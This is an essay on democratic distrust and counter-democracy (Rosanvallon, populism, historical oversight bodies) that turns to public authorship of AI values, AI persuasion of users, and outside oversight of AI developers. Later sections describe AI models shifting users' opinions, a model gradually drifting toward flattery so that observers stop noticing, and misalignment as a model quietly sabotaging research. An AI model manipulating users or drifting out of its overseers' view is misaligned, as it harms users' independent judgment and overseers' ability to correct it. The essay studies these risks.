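Legitimacy therefore has to come from the people represented. Saward argues in *Making Representations* that a claim to represent people gains some democratic legitimacy when an appropriate constituency accepts it under certain conditions. Montanaro's *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives* starts from the principle that people should have some say in decisions that may affect them, and looks for ways they could authorise, guide and penalise a representative without an election. For example, a farmers' association that speaks for villages on both sides of a border could hold open meetings in each village, and its members could leave if it ignored what was said there.

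A watchdog that met these conditions could speak for people, but it could not automatically consent for them. A trade union can sign a wage agreement on its members' behalf because they joined it and can vote out its leaders. If a respected consumer charity approved the water company's prices, residents would have a well-informed opinion to consider, but they could still reasonably say that they had agreed to nothing. The charity's approval would count as theirs only if they had given the charity the power to agree for them and could take that power back. People nobody elected can therefore help to authorise a power only if those affected by it have first allowed them to do so.

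## When does organised distrust harm democracy?

Watchdogs can do damage even when they are honest and the public has good reason to listen to them. Suppose a town needs more housing. One group finds overspending in the building contracts, another stops a block of flats beside a park, and a third takes the council to court over its waiting list. None of them has to say where the homes should go or who should pay for them. All three may be right, and the town may still end up with no new homes and a council nobody trusts.

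Rosanvallon calls this kind of result "the unpolitical", meaning civic activity in which people check power but lose sight of a common project, so that nobody works out how the problems of a shared world fit together (p. 22). He prefers the term to "depoliticisation", which suggests that people have lost interest in public life. The people in this town are very active, but their activity leaves the town less able to act as a whole.

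### How checking power pushes it away

Part of the harm comes from the way the three powers work. Watchdogs and protesters prove they are effective by weakening the people in office, so when citizens gain power as watchdogs, their votes count for less. For example, they elect a council and then leave it little room to do what they elected it for. Rosanvallon thinks citizens then come to see government as something outside themselves and treat it as demanding customers would (pp. 253–254). They expect a great deal of politicians but make their demands in a way that takes away the authority politicians would need to meet them, so disappointment is almost inevitable.

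Politicians respond to distrust by becoming cautious. Louis XIV is supposed to have complained that whenever he created a post, he made a hundred people discontented and one ungrateful. In Rosanvallon's view, modern ministers have similar worries because voters think more about what they might lose from a reform than about what they might gain, so avoiding blame is safer than attempting anything large. Citizens then complain that their leaders are timid, which gives them another reason for distrust. Rosanvallon therefore doubts that a bolder leader in the style of de Gaulle or Churchill would solve the problem.

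Politics also becomes harder to understand as a whole. Scrutiny has spread across many bodies that each deal with one subject, and people judge policies case by case because few believe in a general alternative to the way things are. Rosanvallon writes that radicals, who once prepared for a revolution, now point a finger of blame every day.

Without a shared aim, people demand transparency instead. Residents can learn from published accounts what the council spent on housing, but not how much housing the town should have. Rosanvallon argues that when people no longer know what power should do, they worry only about what it should be (p. 258). He finds something similar in business, where companies became more transparent while the pay gap between managers and workers widened.

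This argument resembles an older one that Rosanvallon rejects. In 1975 experts working for the Trilateral Commission, a forum of prominent people from North America, Western Europe and Japan, warned that too much participation would overload governments and make democracies ungovernable. He says events proved them wrong and the real problem is weak electoral institutions alongside overdeveloped counter-democracy, so he doesn't want citizens to participate less. But he also describes governments that cannot act because citizens press them from every side, and he does little to measure how often this happens. The French protesters of 2006 stopped a reform, but the Swiss climate case pushed a government to do more.

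### Populism as distrust without limits

Populists usually claim to speak for a single, pure people against corrupt elites and foreigners. Rosanvallon accepts this description but considers it too broad, because totalitarian movements also claim to embody a united people. He adds that populists take oversight, prevention and judgment so far that these powers crowd out the rest of democracy (pp. 267–273).

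Rosanvallon's example for oversight is Jean-Paul Marat, the revolutionary journalist who called himself the people's eye. Marat began by demanding that citizens keep watch even over rulers they had chosen, which most democrats could accept. But he was soon treating every government as a conspiracy in *L'Ami du peuple*, the newspaper he founded in 1789. Rosanvallon thinks this led to passivity, because rulers under constant attack shut themselves away and citizens could no longer imagine taking their place.

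For prevention, the example is Pierre Poujade's movement, which grew out of a French tax revolt. Its candidates ran for parliament in 1956 with no platform except opposition, and posters across the country read, "Throw the incumbents out!" The movement suddenly succeeded at the polls, but Rosanvallon regards it as almost a caricature of negative politics. Such movements can get angry people to protest and vote without giving them a constructive goal.

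Of the three powers, judgment changes most under populism. A court hears the accused and rules on a particular act, whereas populists convict whole groups, such as politicians, immigrants or people on benefits. Rosanvallon says that they turn the courtroom into a circus or a "theater of cruelty", and that punishment is the only justice that interests them. He compares them to the sycophants of Athens, where any citizen could bring charges and the sycophants used this right to blackmail officials. The sycophants called themselves the people's watchdogs, so the name is weak evidence that a group serves the public.

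Distrust of elites can therefore be either democratic or dangerous. In *Die Organisation des Politischen* (2016), the political theorist Felix Heidenreich accepts that citizens need ways to express distrust and that these become populist when used to excess. In a later English chapter, in the volume by Flügel-Martinsen and colleagues, he objects that this view makes populism a matter of degree, and nobody can say how much suspicion is too much. He also argues that pure refusal cannot define a populist party, because France's Front National made fairly concrete proposals.

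Rosanvallon's examples suggest that it is better to judge distrust by whether officials could satisfy their critics than by how much of it there is. The French students dropped their campaign once parliament had repealed the employment contract, and some Brazilian voters rewarded mayors whose audits were clean, but nothing a minister did would have reassured Marat. Rosanvallon also insists that no person or group can be the only voice of the people's discontent (p. 300), which is what populists claim to be. This second test fits the Front National better, since a party can have a detailed programme and still claim that it alone speaks for the real people.

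### Can the theory keep populism out?

The historian Gareth Stedman Jones raises a more basic doubt in his foreword to Rosanvallon's book. Rosanvallon calls counter-democracy "an authentic political form" and includes informal protest in it as well as official institutions. Stedman Jones finds it difficult to see how anyone could deny populism a recognised place in the political system if all of this counts as an authentic political form.

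Part of the answer is that Rosanvallon can recognise a form of politics without approving of everything people do with it. He sets out to evaluate counter-democracy as well as describe it, and populism in his sense undermines the democracy that counter-democracy is meant to support. He can therefore call populism a failure of counter-democracy, but that doesn't give him grounds for excluding it from politics. Populists mostly enter the political system by winning elections. His theory has no means of stopping them, and it shouldn't have one unless democracies are to ban parties for being too distrustful. Stedman Jones is right that the theory leaves the way open to populists, but voters could elect them even if nobody had written about counter-democracy.

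The political theorist Nadia Urbinati (2010) makes a different complaint in *Unpolitical Democracy*, about philosophers who support democracy but dislike its partisanship and look for more impartial kinds of judgment. She uses "unpolitical" for this wish, whereas Rosanvallon uses it for what citizens do. She objects that these philosophers use deliberation as an antidote to democratic procedures, have a negative conception of democracy, and dissolve political judgment into a kind of judgment designed for questions of justice.

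In the town that needs housing, for example, a court can decide whether the council broke the law, but not whether residents should prefer a park to forty flats, because neither choice is wrongdoing. People have to settle that question by taking sides, arguing and voting.

Urbinati (2014), in *Democracy Disfigured*, later counted both the unpolitical and the populist among the disfigurements of democracy. Her theory, which Bíba (2024) discusses in *Democracy and Opinion*, treats representative democracy as a diarchy, or rule by two powers. These are will, which citizens exercise through votes and laws, and opinion, which they form and express in public. The two have to influence each other but stay separate. Experts threaten this separation if they want correct answers to replace partisan argument, and populists threaten it when they present one body of opinion as the will of the whole people.

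Rosanvallon has a good reply to the charge about deliberation. He warns that discussion can harden opinions, that some groups have far more resources for it than others, and that arguments over pensions and taxes will never be calm or technical (pp. 298 and 313). He also partly concedes that his subject is negative, since "the unpolitical" is his own term for the danger. The charge about judgment is harder for him to answer, because he gives much more thought to courts and watchdogs than to the parties that turn disagreements into programmes people can vote for.

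### Is distrust earned or corrosive?

Distrust does less harm when officials deserve it. The political scientist Pippa Norris develops this point in *In Praise of Skepticism* (2022), which uses surveys of more than 650,000 people in over 100 societies across four decades to compare people's trust in institutions with how those institutions perform. In her terms, sceptics judge performance fairly accurately, cynics underestimate it, and the credulous overestimate it. High trust is not always a good sign, because people may trust a government that censors the evidence against it. On this view, a fall in trust is a problem only if the government is at least as trustworthy as before. Her approach requires a fair measure of performance, which is harder to find for honesty than for economic growth.

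The Brazilian voters who judged mayors by their audits were sceptics in Norris's sense, but other research suggests that low trust does harm even when people have reasons for it. A meta-analysis by the political scientist Daniel Devine, *Does Political Trust Matter?* (2024), combined dozens of studies and found small to moderate links between trust and whether people vote, which parties they choose, which policies they support and whether they comply with rules. Most of these studies compared people at one moment, so they cannot show that distrust caused the differences. Rosanvallon cites an earlier finding that people tolerate corruption more as they become more disenchanted with democracy (p. 11). This is worrying for oversight, because exposing a bribe achieves little among people who assume that everyone takes bribes. But corruption may also have caused the disenchantment.

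In the volume by Flügel-Martinsen and colleagues, Heidenreich discusses the sociologist Piotr Sztompka's explanation of how the same controls can build or destroy trust. People trust an institution more readily if they know they can act against it when it betrays them. A patient may feel safer with a surgeon because a complaints board exists. But if the board hears new cases every week, patients will reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the surgeons. Sztompka thinks there is a threshold beyond which controls start to destroy trust, but he does not say where it lies.

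How people act on their distrust also depends on who organises it. By 2012, financial crisis had discredited established politicians in both Iceland and Hungary. In October of that year, Icelandic voters backed a draft constitution in an advisory referendum, after ordinary citizens had debated it online and in person, according to Reset DOC's *Between hegemony and distrust*. Iceland's parliament never adopted the draft. A few months after the referendum, the Hungarian prime minister, Viktor Orbán, pushed constitutional changes into law through a parliament that his party controlled, and dismissed the European Union's concerns by saying that people worry about their bills.

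### Two attempts to give distrust an office

Distrust might do less harm if a constitution defined its role. Pennsylvania tried this in 1776 with a Council of Censors, which voters elected from the state's cities and counties. Rosanvallon describes its powers as considerable. It could issue warnings, take officials to court, recommend the repeal of unconstitutional laws and call a convention to change the constitution (pp. 89–90). It was supposed to meet every seven years. French reformers admired the plan, and Benjamin Franklin helped a French duke translate the constitution that contained it.

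The council held only one session, in 1783, before a new state constitution abolished it in 1790. Conservatives had gained ground by then, but Rosanvallon thinks the council was also flawed. Its members split into radicals and moderates, just like the politicians they were meant to supervise. Once the censors were having the same disputes as the legislature, people saw little reason to keep both. It seemed simpler to let the majority and the opposition confront each other directly and to rely on a second chamber and the courts.

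France's attempt came in 1800 with the Tribunate, an assembly of 100 members. It could debate bills, denounce ministers and point out abuses, while a separate Legislative Body voted on the bills in silence. Napoleon Bonaparte, who already dominated the government as First Consul, immediately tried to restrict it. The first bill he sent to the Tribunate let the government set a date for each debate and treated the members as consenting if they had not voted by then. Bonaparte complained that they were useless when things went well and "a veritable alarm bell" when anything went wrong, but overseers are meant to raise the alarm when something goes wrong.

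The Tribunate's defenders also struggled to explain its purpose. Benjamin Constant, a member, insisted that it was not a permanent opposition, but he could do little to define it beyond praising its independence and courage. Rosanvallon thinks Constant never separated the Tribunate's liberal purpose from its democratic one (pp. 97–98). Constant later abandoned the idea in favour of a neutral power that would judge disputes between the other powers, much like a constitutional court.

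Rosanvallon concludes that the Tribunate and Pennsylvania's council both failed for structural reasons, because no institution can oversee politics while staying entirely untouched by it (p. 299). The evidence for this is weak. The Tribunate mainly shows that an aspiring dictator will not tolerate an overseer, and Pennsylvania's council met only once. Vermont copied the council and kept it until 1870, though its censors were hardly free of politics either, which suggests that an overseer can be useful for a long time without being fully independent of politics.

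### Mixing the remedies

Since no single body can do the job, Rosanvallon proposes what he calls a modern mixed regime (pp. 313–315). Medieval writers wanted to combine monarchy, aristocracy and democracy so that each would make up for the faults of the others. His version combines three parts of democracy: elected government, counter-democracy, and deciding together what kind of society people want. Elected politicians turn into a ruling class if citizens don't challenge them. Those challenges can become populist unless people also argue about common aims. That argument can become empty theory, or a longing for a strong leader who will decide for everyone, unless institutions and critics keep it tied to real conflicts.

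Rosanvallon suggests that citizens could sit on boards that evaluate public agencies, that a lottery could choose some members of investigative bodies, and that juries could try corruption cases. French presidents, who can dissolve parliament without giving a reason, would have to explain their decisions, as would constitutional courts. He prefers this requirement to electing judges because an election holds voters' interest only briefly, whereas judges would have to give reasons in every case (pp. 304–306).

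Rosanvallon is much vaguer about how to decide on common aims, the part meant to cure the unpolitical. He wants politics to make society "legible", so that people can see who pays for whom and argue about whether it is fair. A debate on pensions, for example, would set out what each generation puts in and takes out. This is a sensible answer to the housing problem too, since residents who could see who gains and loses from each site would at least be arguing about the same thing. But he admits he has no institution to propose for this, and it is unclear who would start the debate.

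Rosanvallon's *Good Government* (2015, English translation 2018) is about presidents and prime ministers, whose power has grown at the expense of parliaments. In the volume by Flügel-Martinsen and colleagues, Anna Hollendung explains that he dismisses literal self-government as impossible, because governing always separates those who govern from those they govern. To give citizens more control over the executive, he proposes a council to monitor how democracy is working, public commissions to examine how governments make policy, and citizens' watchdog organisations.

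Heidenreich finds these proposals unconvincing. The council would run on a collegial basis, like the Académie française, the body of eminent writers and scholars that guards the French language. He argues in the volume by Flügel-Martinsen and colleagues that its rulings against politicians could look like one part of the elite attacking another, and populists would gladly describe them that way. Pennsylvania had the opposite difficulty, because electing its censors gave them a mandate but also brought in the party divisions. Choosing members by lottery might avoid both problems, though they would still need expert help and might come to depend on it.

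Heidenreich would rather start with political parties, which already combine trust and distrust. Members choose leaders and write programmes, but they also watch those leaders and sometimes remove them. Heidenreich argues that the law largely determines whether this conflict is productive. German law requires parties to be democratic internally and sets formal stages for expelling a member. In the Netherlands, by contrast, Geert Wilders was for years the only member of the Party for Freedom, so nobody inside it could vote against him. Rosanvallon passes over parties because their membership has shrunk and they increasingly exist to serve a president or prime minister. These problems are as much a reason to repair parties as to give up on them, since a party that hopes to run the town has to say where the homes will go and who will pay.

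However, good party law does not prevent populism. The Alternative for Germany has to follow the same rules as every other German party, and it came second in the 2025 federal election. The rules probably do more to stop one person from owning a party than to stop voters from choosing one that thrives on distrust.

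## What if AI has shaped the public that is asked to author its values?

Voters can replace a party they distrust, but they don't elect the people who decide how an AI model behaves. Developers have started to ask members of the public for their views, so far in small exercises that they could easily enlarge. Enlarging them would not solve another problem, which is that some AI users have probably picked up opinions from the same models that developers now want them to judge.

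### From a written text to a model's behaviour

A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of human writing. At that stage it can imitate a nurse or a swindler. Its developer then trains it further to behave in the one particular way that the model specification describes.

Two of the best-known specifications come from American companies. Anthropic published the current constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, published its first Model Spec in 2024 and has revised it several times, including in August 2026.

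OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks for help with a business plan for a tobacco company. Under the Model Spec, the model should help without first asking the user to justify the business ethically. To teach a model this, developers typically gather several answers to the same request, and human raters or another AI model judge which ones fit best. Training then makes the model more likely to give answers like the highly rated ones. With enough examples, it will usually handle similar requests that nobody rated, such as one about opening a casino.

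Anthropic also has Claude write practice conversations and rank responses according to the constitution. Joe Carlsmith, one of the constitution's lead authors, told an audience at Yale Law School that such documents matter more for creating and grading training data than as instructions to a model. *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions* (Carlsmith, 2026) compares the constitution to a guide for raising the model, which need not work much like a law. A single sentence in the constitution can therefore affect thousands of training examples, and through them the answers given to people who have never heard of the document.

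Few people write the documents that set out an AI's values. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) names five people as authors, along with "several Claude models" and many other contributors, and thanks reviewers from outside the company. Amanda Askell wrote most of it. According to the online version, the document is the final authority on Anthropic's vision for Claude, though it doesn't fully cover some specialised models. OpenAI's Model Spec has more authors. Anyone at the company can propose a change, dozens of employees have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version.

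Users have some control too. The Model Spec separates hard rules, which users cannot override, from defaults, which they can. A user can ask the model to make fun of them, though it would normally avoid insults, but no request should get it to help build a bomb. Users can therefore adjust how the model treats them, but they have no say over the hard rules or over what the model does for everybody else.

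### What the public has contributed

Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* describes a 2023 experiment in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked about 1,000 American adults to help pick rules for a chatbot. The organisers wanted a sample roughly representative of the country by age, gender, income and region, according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements and can add their own.

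The researchers turned the most popular statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the constitution's ideas overlapped with those in the one Anthropic had written. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) found that the model trained on the public's constitution was less biased on nine social dimensions than a model trained on Anthropic's, and performed just as well on other tasks. But this was a research model. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had adopted one principle from the exercise, about respect for disability rights.

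OpenAI followed the pilot studies described in its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (February 2025) with a larger project later that year. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States, and all had to be able to read English. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) explains that each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects, and gave reasons. OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, which the participants did not read.

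Participants agreed with GPT-5 Thinking's ranking about 80% of the time. This suggests the Model Spec was not drastically different from what they wanted, but the figure depends on how the model interpreted some vague rules, and OpenAI warns that another model might interpret them differently. Most of the disagreement concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

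The participants' answers led to some changes in the text. LLMBase's news summary, *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), reports that one change clarified that the model may write political content on any topic for a broad or unspecified audience. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list improvements based on this public input among the changes to the September 2025 version. But OpenAI rejected another popular request, for political content tailored to particular groups or people, because it could help someone target voters individually on a large scale. It also put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research.

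Public input was also less likely to change the rules with the most authority. OpenAI acknowledges this, and there is a case for it, since a rule against helping terrorists should not depend on one survey. As a result, the public has the least influence over the rules that users cannot change for themselves.

In January 2026 OpenAI published *CoVal*, a second study based on the same participants' answers. To learn why people preferred one response to another, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) compiled about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 requests. One request came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without getting sued. Participants wanted the model to warn the manager about the law and challenge the stereotype, but some of the criteria they considered conflicted, such as making a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral tone.

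The team then tested whether these criteria could predict which new responses people would prefer. In a follow-up with 982 people, 297 of them new to the project, participants preferred the higher-scoring response a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hitzig and colleagues present the collection as a tool for studying disagreement and checking models, so it did not itself give the public more power over the Model Spec. They acknowledge that the shorter version, with up to four compatible criteria for each request, often reflects the group's dominant views.

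Participants in the 2023 experiment could vote on rules that others had proposed on Polis, but in OpenAI's study, nobody else saw the criteria a participant added. A thousand people each gave their opinion without a chance to persuade one another or agree on a common position, which is a large part of what it means for a public to write its own rules.

Anthropic's *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* (2026) describes the company's more recent discussions with scholars, clergy, philosophers and ethicists from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. People with long training in ethics may notice questions that a survey would leave out. But the company chose whom to invite, and a priest or philosopher does not necessarily speak for everyone in their tradition.

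### Unasked, overruled or already influenced

When popular authorship fails, the remedy depends on whether developers never asked the public, asked and then overruled the answer, or asked after AI had already changed people's opinions.

Most people have still never been asked. A random sample of 1,000 people can describe a whole country fairly well, so size alone is not the problem. But OpenAI's participants had to read English, and both companies chose the questions. Nobody in the 2025 exercise could vote on whether the company should have the last word or how it should order its priorities. Developers could fix much of this by asking more people, in more languages, about more important matters.

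OpenAI overruled the participants who wanted tailored political content, and it may well have been right. Participants ranked single responses without considering what would happen if a campaign sent a million different messages to a million voters, and OpenAI wanted more deliberation and expert advice before making changes with larger consequences. But people who are overruled, even for a good reason, have not authored the result. OpenAI also did not check its final proposals with the participants. The remedy would be to give the public a binding vote on some questions, or at least to let participants hear the objection and answer it.

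OpenAI overruled these participants partly to protect the public from manipulation by AI. If such manipulation is a serious danger, it could also affect the people who answer the next survey. A larger sample or a binding vote wouldn't solve this problem, because developers would still be counting opinions that their own models had helped to form.

This influence could also come from the exercise itself. AI models wrote the responses that OpenAI's participants ranked, and a model helped identify what the participants wanted and propose changes to the text. If every response had been too deferential to the user, participants could have complained in their comments, but they could not have ranked a better one first.

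### How far AI can move opinions

Several large experiments have shown that a short exchange with an AI model can change what people think. In the largest, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), almost 77,000 people in the United Kingdom discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models, most of which had instructions to persuade them. They then rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. On average, a conversation moved people about 9 points towards the model's side compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of training and instructions moved them about 16 points.

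When the team contacted some participants again a month later, between 36% and 42% of the original effect of a conversation with one model, GPT-4o, remained. The models persuaded people mainly by supplying a lot of information, and tailoring the arguments to the individual added little. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

Voting intentions seem harder to change in some countries than in others. *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) describes experiments in which people talked to a model that argued for one of the leading candidates in a national election. Among about 2,300 Americans in 2024, a model supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, the model moved opposing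 voters by about 10 points. Americans had probably already heard more about Trump and Harris, which would leave a model with less to tell them.

People in these experiments knew they were in an argument, but an assistant that helps someone write can influence them less visibly. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026), Williams-Ceci and colleagues asked 2,582 people to write about social and political questions. Some had an assistant that suggested how to finish their sentences and consistently favoured one side. Their views moved towards that side, and moved further than the views of people who read similar suggestions as ordinary text. Most did not notice that the assistant was biased or had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before or after they wrote did not reduce the effect.

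These results show that AI can change people's opinions, even when they have been told to be careful, but not that it has already changed what the public wants from AI models. The studies covered political issues, and the researchers deliberately made the models take sides. Developers say they try to prevent this in ordinary use. OpenAI, for example, promises never to use its own hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity. But using a model every day for years exposes people to it far more than a single conversation does, and a developer can influence users without meaning to. If a model always treats privacy as more important than convenience, some of its users will probably come to agree.

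Researchers could test this more directly by giving people who rarely use AI free access to one of two models with different values, then asking them six months later how an AI model should behave. If each group moved towards its model's values, surveys of users would be much weaker evidence of what the public independently wants.

### Why distrust might still work

The hope is that citizens who cannot freely author a model's values can still challenge them. This hope starts from a weakness in consent, which is that people's approval of something is good evidence that it suits them only if they would have been likely to reject it if it didn't. The philosopher Jon Elster, in *Sour Grapes* (1983), discussed people who adjust what they want to what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. A user who has grown used to a model may similarly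 come to approve of whatever values it has.

Suppose, for illustration, that 80% of people approve of a model if its values suit them, and 20% do if its values don't. Approval is then four times as likely when the values suit people, and an objection is four times as likely when they don't. Now suppose that years of use raise the approval rates to 95% and 70%. Approval becomes weak evidence that the values suit people, because it is only about 1.4 times as likely when they do. But people who object to a model that has been encouraging them to like it probably have a reason, so each objection becomes stronger evidence than before. An objection is now six times as likely when the values don't suit people (30% against 5%).

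Challenging an AI model also requires less of a person than authoring its values. An author should have formed their own view of what those values ought to be, while a challenger only has to show that something is wrong. Suppose a woman learns most of what she knows about mortgages from a chatbot, then tests it and finds that it gives cautious advice to women and bolder advice to men with the same income. Where she got her ideas about mortgages doesn't matter, nor does what she would have thought of AI if she had never used it, because anyone can repeat her test and see whether she is right.

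This makes distrust attractive when nobody can identify an untouched public will. People have never formed their opinions in isolation. Citizens grow up under a constitution, learn about it at school and then vote under it, yet few would say their consent is worthless. AI is unusual because a handful of companies can revise its influence centrally, and because it reaches people while they are working out what they think. A public that can still object to particular results has some protection, even if its general approval no longer proves much.

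### When the challengers have changed too

The reply is that a challenger needs standards, and AI may have shaped those too. The woman with the mortgage advice noticed unequal treatment because she already believed that a bank should treat men and women alike. But if a model gradually becomes more flattering, and its users come to see flattery as ordinary politeness, they will not report it as a fault. In the invented numbers, 80% of people objected to a bad model before it influenced them, and only 30% did afterwards. Each later objection was better evidence, but there were fewer of them, and if the influence were strong enough there might be none.

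How much this influence matters depends on the complaint. A wrong drug dose is wrong however many people trust the model that gave it. It is also fairly easy to establish that a developer broke a promise in its published specification. Complaints about tone, deference or whose interests should come first depend much more on what people have come to expect, and these are the questions the public most needs to decide for itself.

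A steady change can escape notice, as a simple example with invented numbers illustrates. The example treats values as positions on a single line, which real values are not. An AI model and its observers start at the same point, and the model's values then drift by 1 unit in each period. The observers measure the gap between the model and their own standard, and raise an alarm if it reaches 4. After each measurement they get used to what they have seen, so their standard moves 30% of the way towards the model.

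In the first period the gap is 1. The observers close 30% of it, which leaves 0.7, and the next drift brings it to 1.7. Each later gap is 0.7 times the previous one plus the new drift.

| Period | Gap from the observers' standard, drift of 1 | Gap from a fixed text, drift of 1 | Gap from the observers' standard, drift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 2 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 2.19 | 3 | 4.38 |
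| 4 | 2.53 | 4 | 5.07 |
| 20 | 3.33 | 20 | 6.66 |

With a drift of 1, the gap levels off near 3.33 and the alarm never sounds, because the observers then close about 1 unit per period, as much as the model adds. After twenty periods, the AI model has moved 20 units and the observers' own standard has moved almost 17, so they see a gap of only about 3.33. Someone who had compared the model with a fixed text from the start would have seen a gap of 4 in the fourth period.

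A faster change is easier to catch. With a drift of 2, the observers raise the alarm in the third period, before they have had time to adapt. The gap levels off at the drift divided by the share of the gap that observers close each period, so with these settings they will miss any steady drift of 1.2 units or less. The result also depends heavily on how quickly people adapt. If they closed only 20% of the gap each period, they would notice even the slower drift, in the eighth period. Nobody has measured this rate for real users, and it cannot be estimated from the persuasion experiments, which covered single conversations or writing tasks rather than years of use.

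A fixed text is therefore useful to people who do not entirely trust their own standards. Anthropic lets anyone copy its constitution for any purpose, and OpenAI publishes a record of changes to the Model Spec, so outsiders can keep dated versions and compare them. They would still have to find out whether the models follow the text. An old text can also be a bad guide. OpenAI only added principles for agents (models that take actions such as sending emails or buying things) in September 2025, and a model that had moved away from the older text on this point might well have improved. In the illustration, a gap of 4 means that something has changed, and people still have to decide whether they like the change. The text also records what the developer intended when writing it, which may not be what the public would have chosen.

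The illustration leaves out people who use no AI. Unless their friends, newspapers or schools passed on the model's influence, their standard would not move with the model's, and they would see the gap and raise the alarm in the fourth period, just as someone with a fixed text would. The illustration also treats all observers as one person. Real observers disagree, use different models and adapt at different speeds, so one stubborn critic may notice a problem that thousands of satisfied users have missed. But most other people could no longer see the problem, and the critic would need some way to make a developer take the report seriously.

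## What can outsiders learn about AI developers and their models' values?

A critic who has kept an old copy of a model specification still has to find out whether the model follows it. Auditors in Brazil could go through a town's receipts, but AI developers mostly decide what outsiders may see. Outsiders have examined the models' safety most closely, and one group of evaluators has office space inside a developer. Several organisations grade developers' promises. Far fewer people check whether a model's values match the published ones, and most of them are academics using the same products as everyone else.

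### Grading the promises

The best-known report card on AI companies is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. The institute surveys the companies and asks a panel of independent experts to judge each company's safety practices. For the summer 2026 edition, the experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using American school grades from A (4 points) to F (0 points).

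| Company | Score | Grade, summer 2026 | Grade, winter 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | Not graded |

Four companies got a lower grade than in the previous edition and only Meta got a higher one. The leading companies did best on sharing information, where Anthropic earned a B+. They did worst on "existential safety", which covers their plans for controlling much more powerful AI, and none got more than a D+. The reviewers said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary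 system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement.

The AI Safety Index's grades combine very different things. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely a particular model performs in use. A company can probably raise its grade by publishing a better policy, much as governments rose in the World Bank's business rankings by rewriting a law.

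*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. It used 100 indicators, on topics such as training data, known risks and how people use the models. The average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored highest, with 95. xAI and Midjourney scored lowest, with 14 each, and shared nothing about their training data or their models' risks, according to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline*.

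The fall in the average exaggerates the change, because Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) made several indicators harder and added four companies, including xAI and Midjourney. Seven companies wrote reports on their own models, but the researchers had to compile the other six reports, including Anthropic's, themselves. The 2025 edition also covers models that their developers have long since replaced, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4.

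Companies sometimes respond to being rated by telling outsiders more. All eight developers in both the 2023 and 2024 editions of the Stanford index improved their scores, by 19 points on average, though OpenAI gained only one. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that in the winter of 2025, five leading companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the first time. These disclosures are not evidence that any company made a model safer to improve its grade.

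The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, tries to catch individual broken promises, which neither index is designed to do. It records the changes that AI companies make to their safety policies. In February 2026 it accused OpenAI of ignoring its own safety framework when it released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. The accusation was serious because a new Californian law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI had rated the model as a high risk for cyberattacks, and The Midas Project said that the framework therefore required extra safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself. Vague wording makes such accusations hard to prove. According to *Fortune*, OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also work alone for long periods.

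Companies also withdraw promises openly. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out nine complaints about Anthropic that Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, published in October 2026. One was that the company had rewritten its safety policy to drop its commitments to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. In a long reply, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the new policy as necessary flexibility, accepted that the company could have handled three of the other matters better, and listed costly things it had done for safety. The exchange shows that this kind of scrutiny can draw an explanation and some admissions from a company that cares about its reputation, but Anthropic did not restore the commitments.

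### What METR saw in Anthropic's risk report

Safety evaluators have been able to look further inside. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, studies whether AI models could cause catastrophic harm. In October 2026 it published a review of the part on misalignment in a risk report that Anthropic had issued in August. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, for instance by quietly sabotaging research it is supposed to help with.

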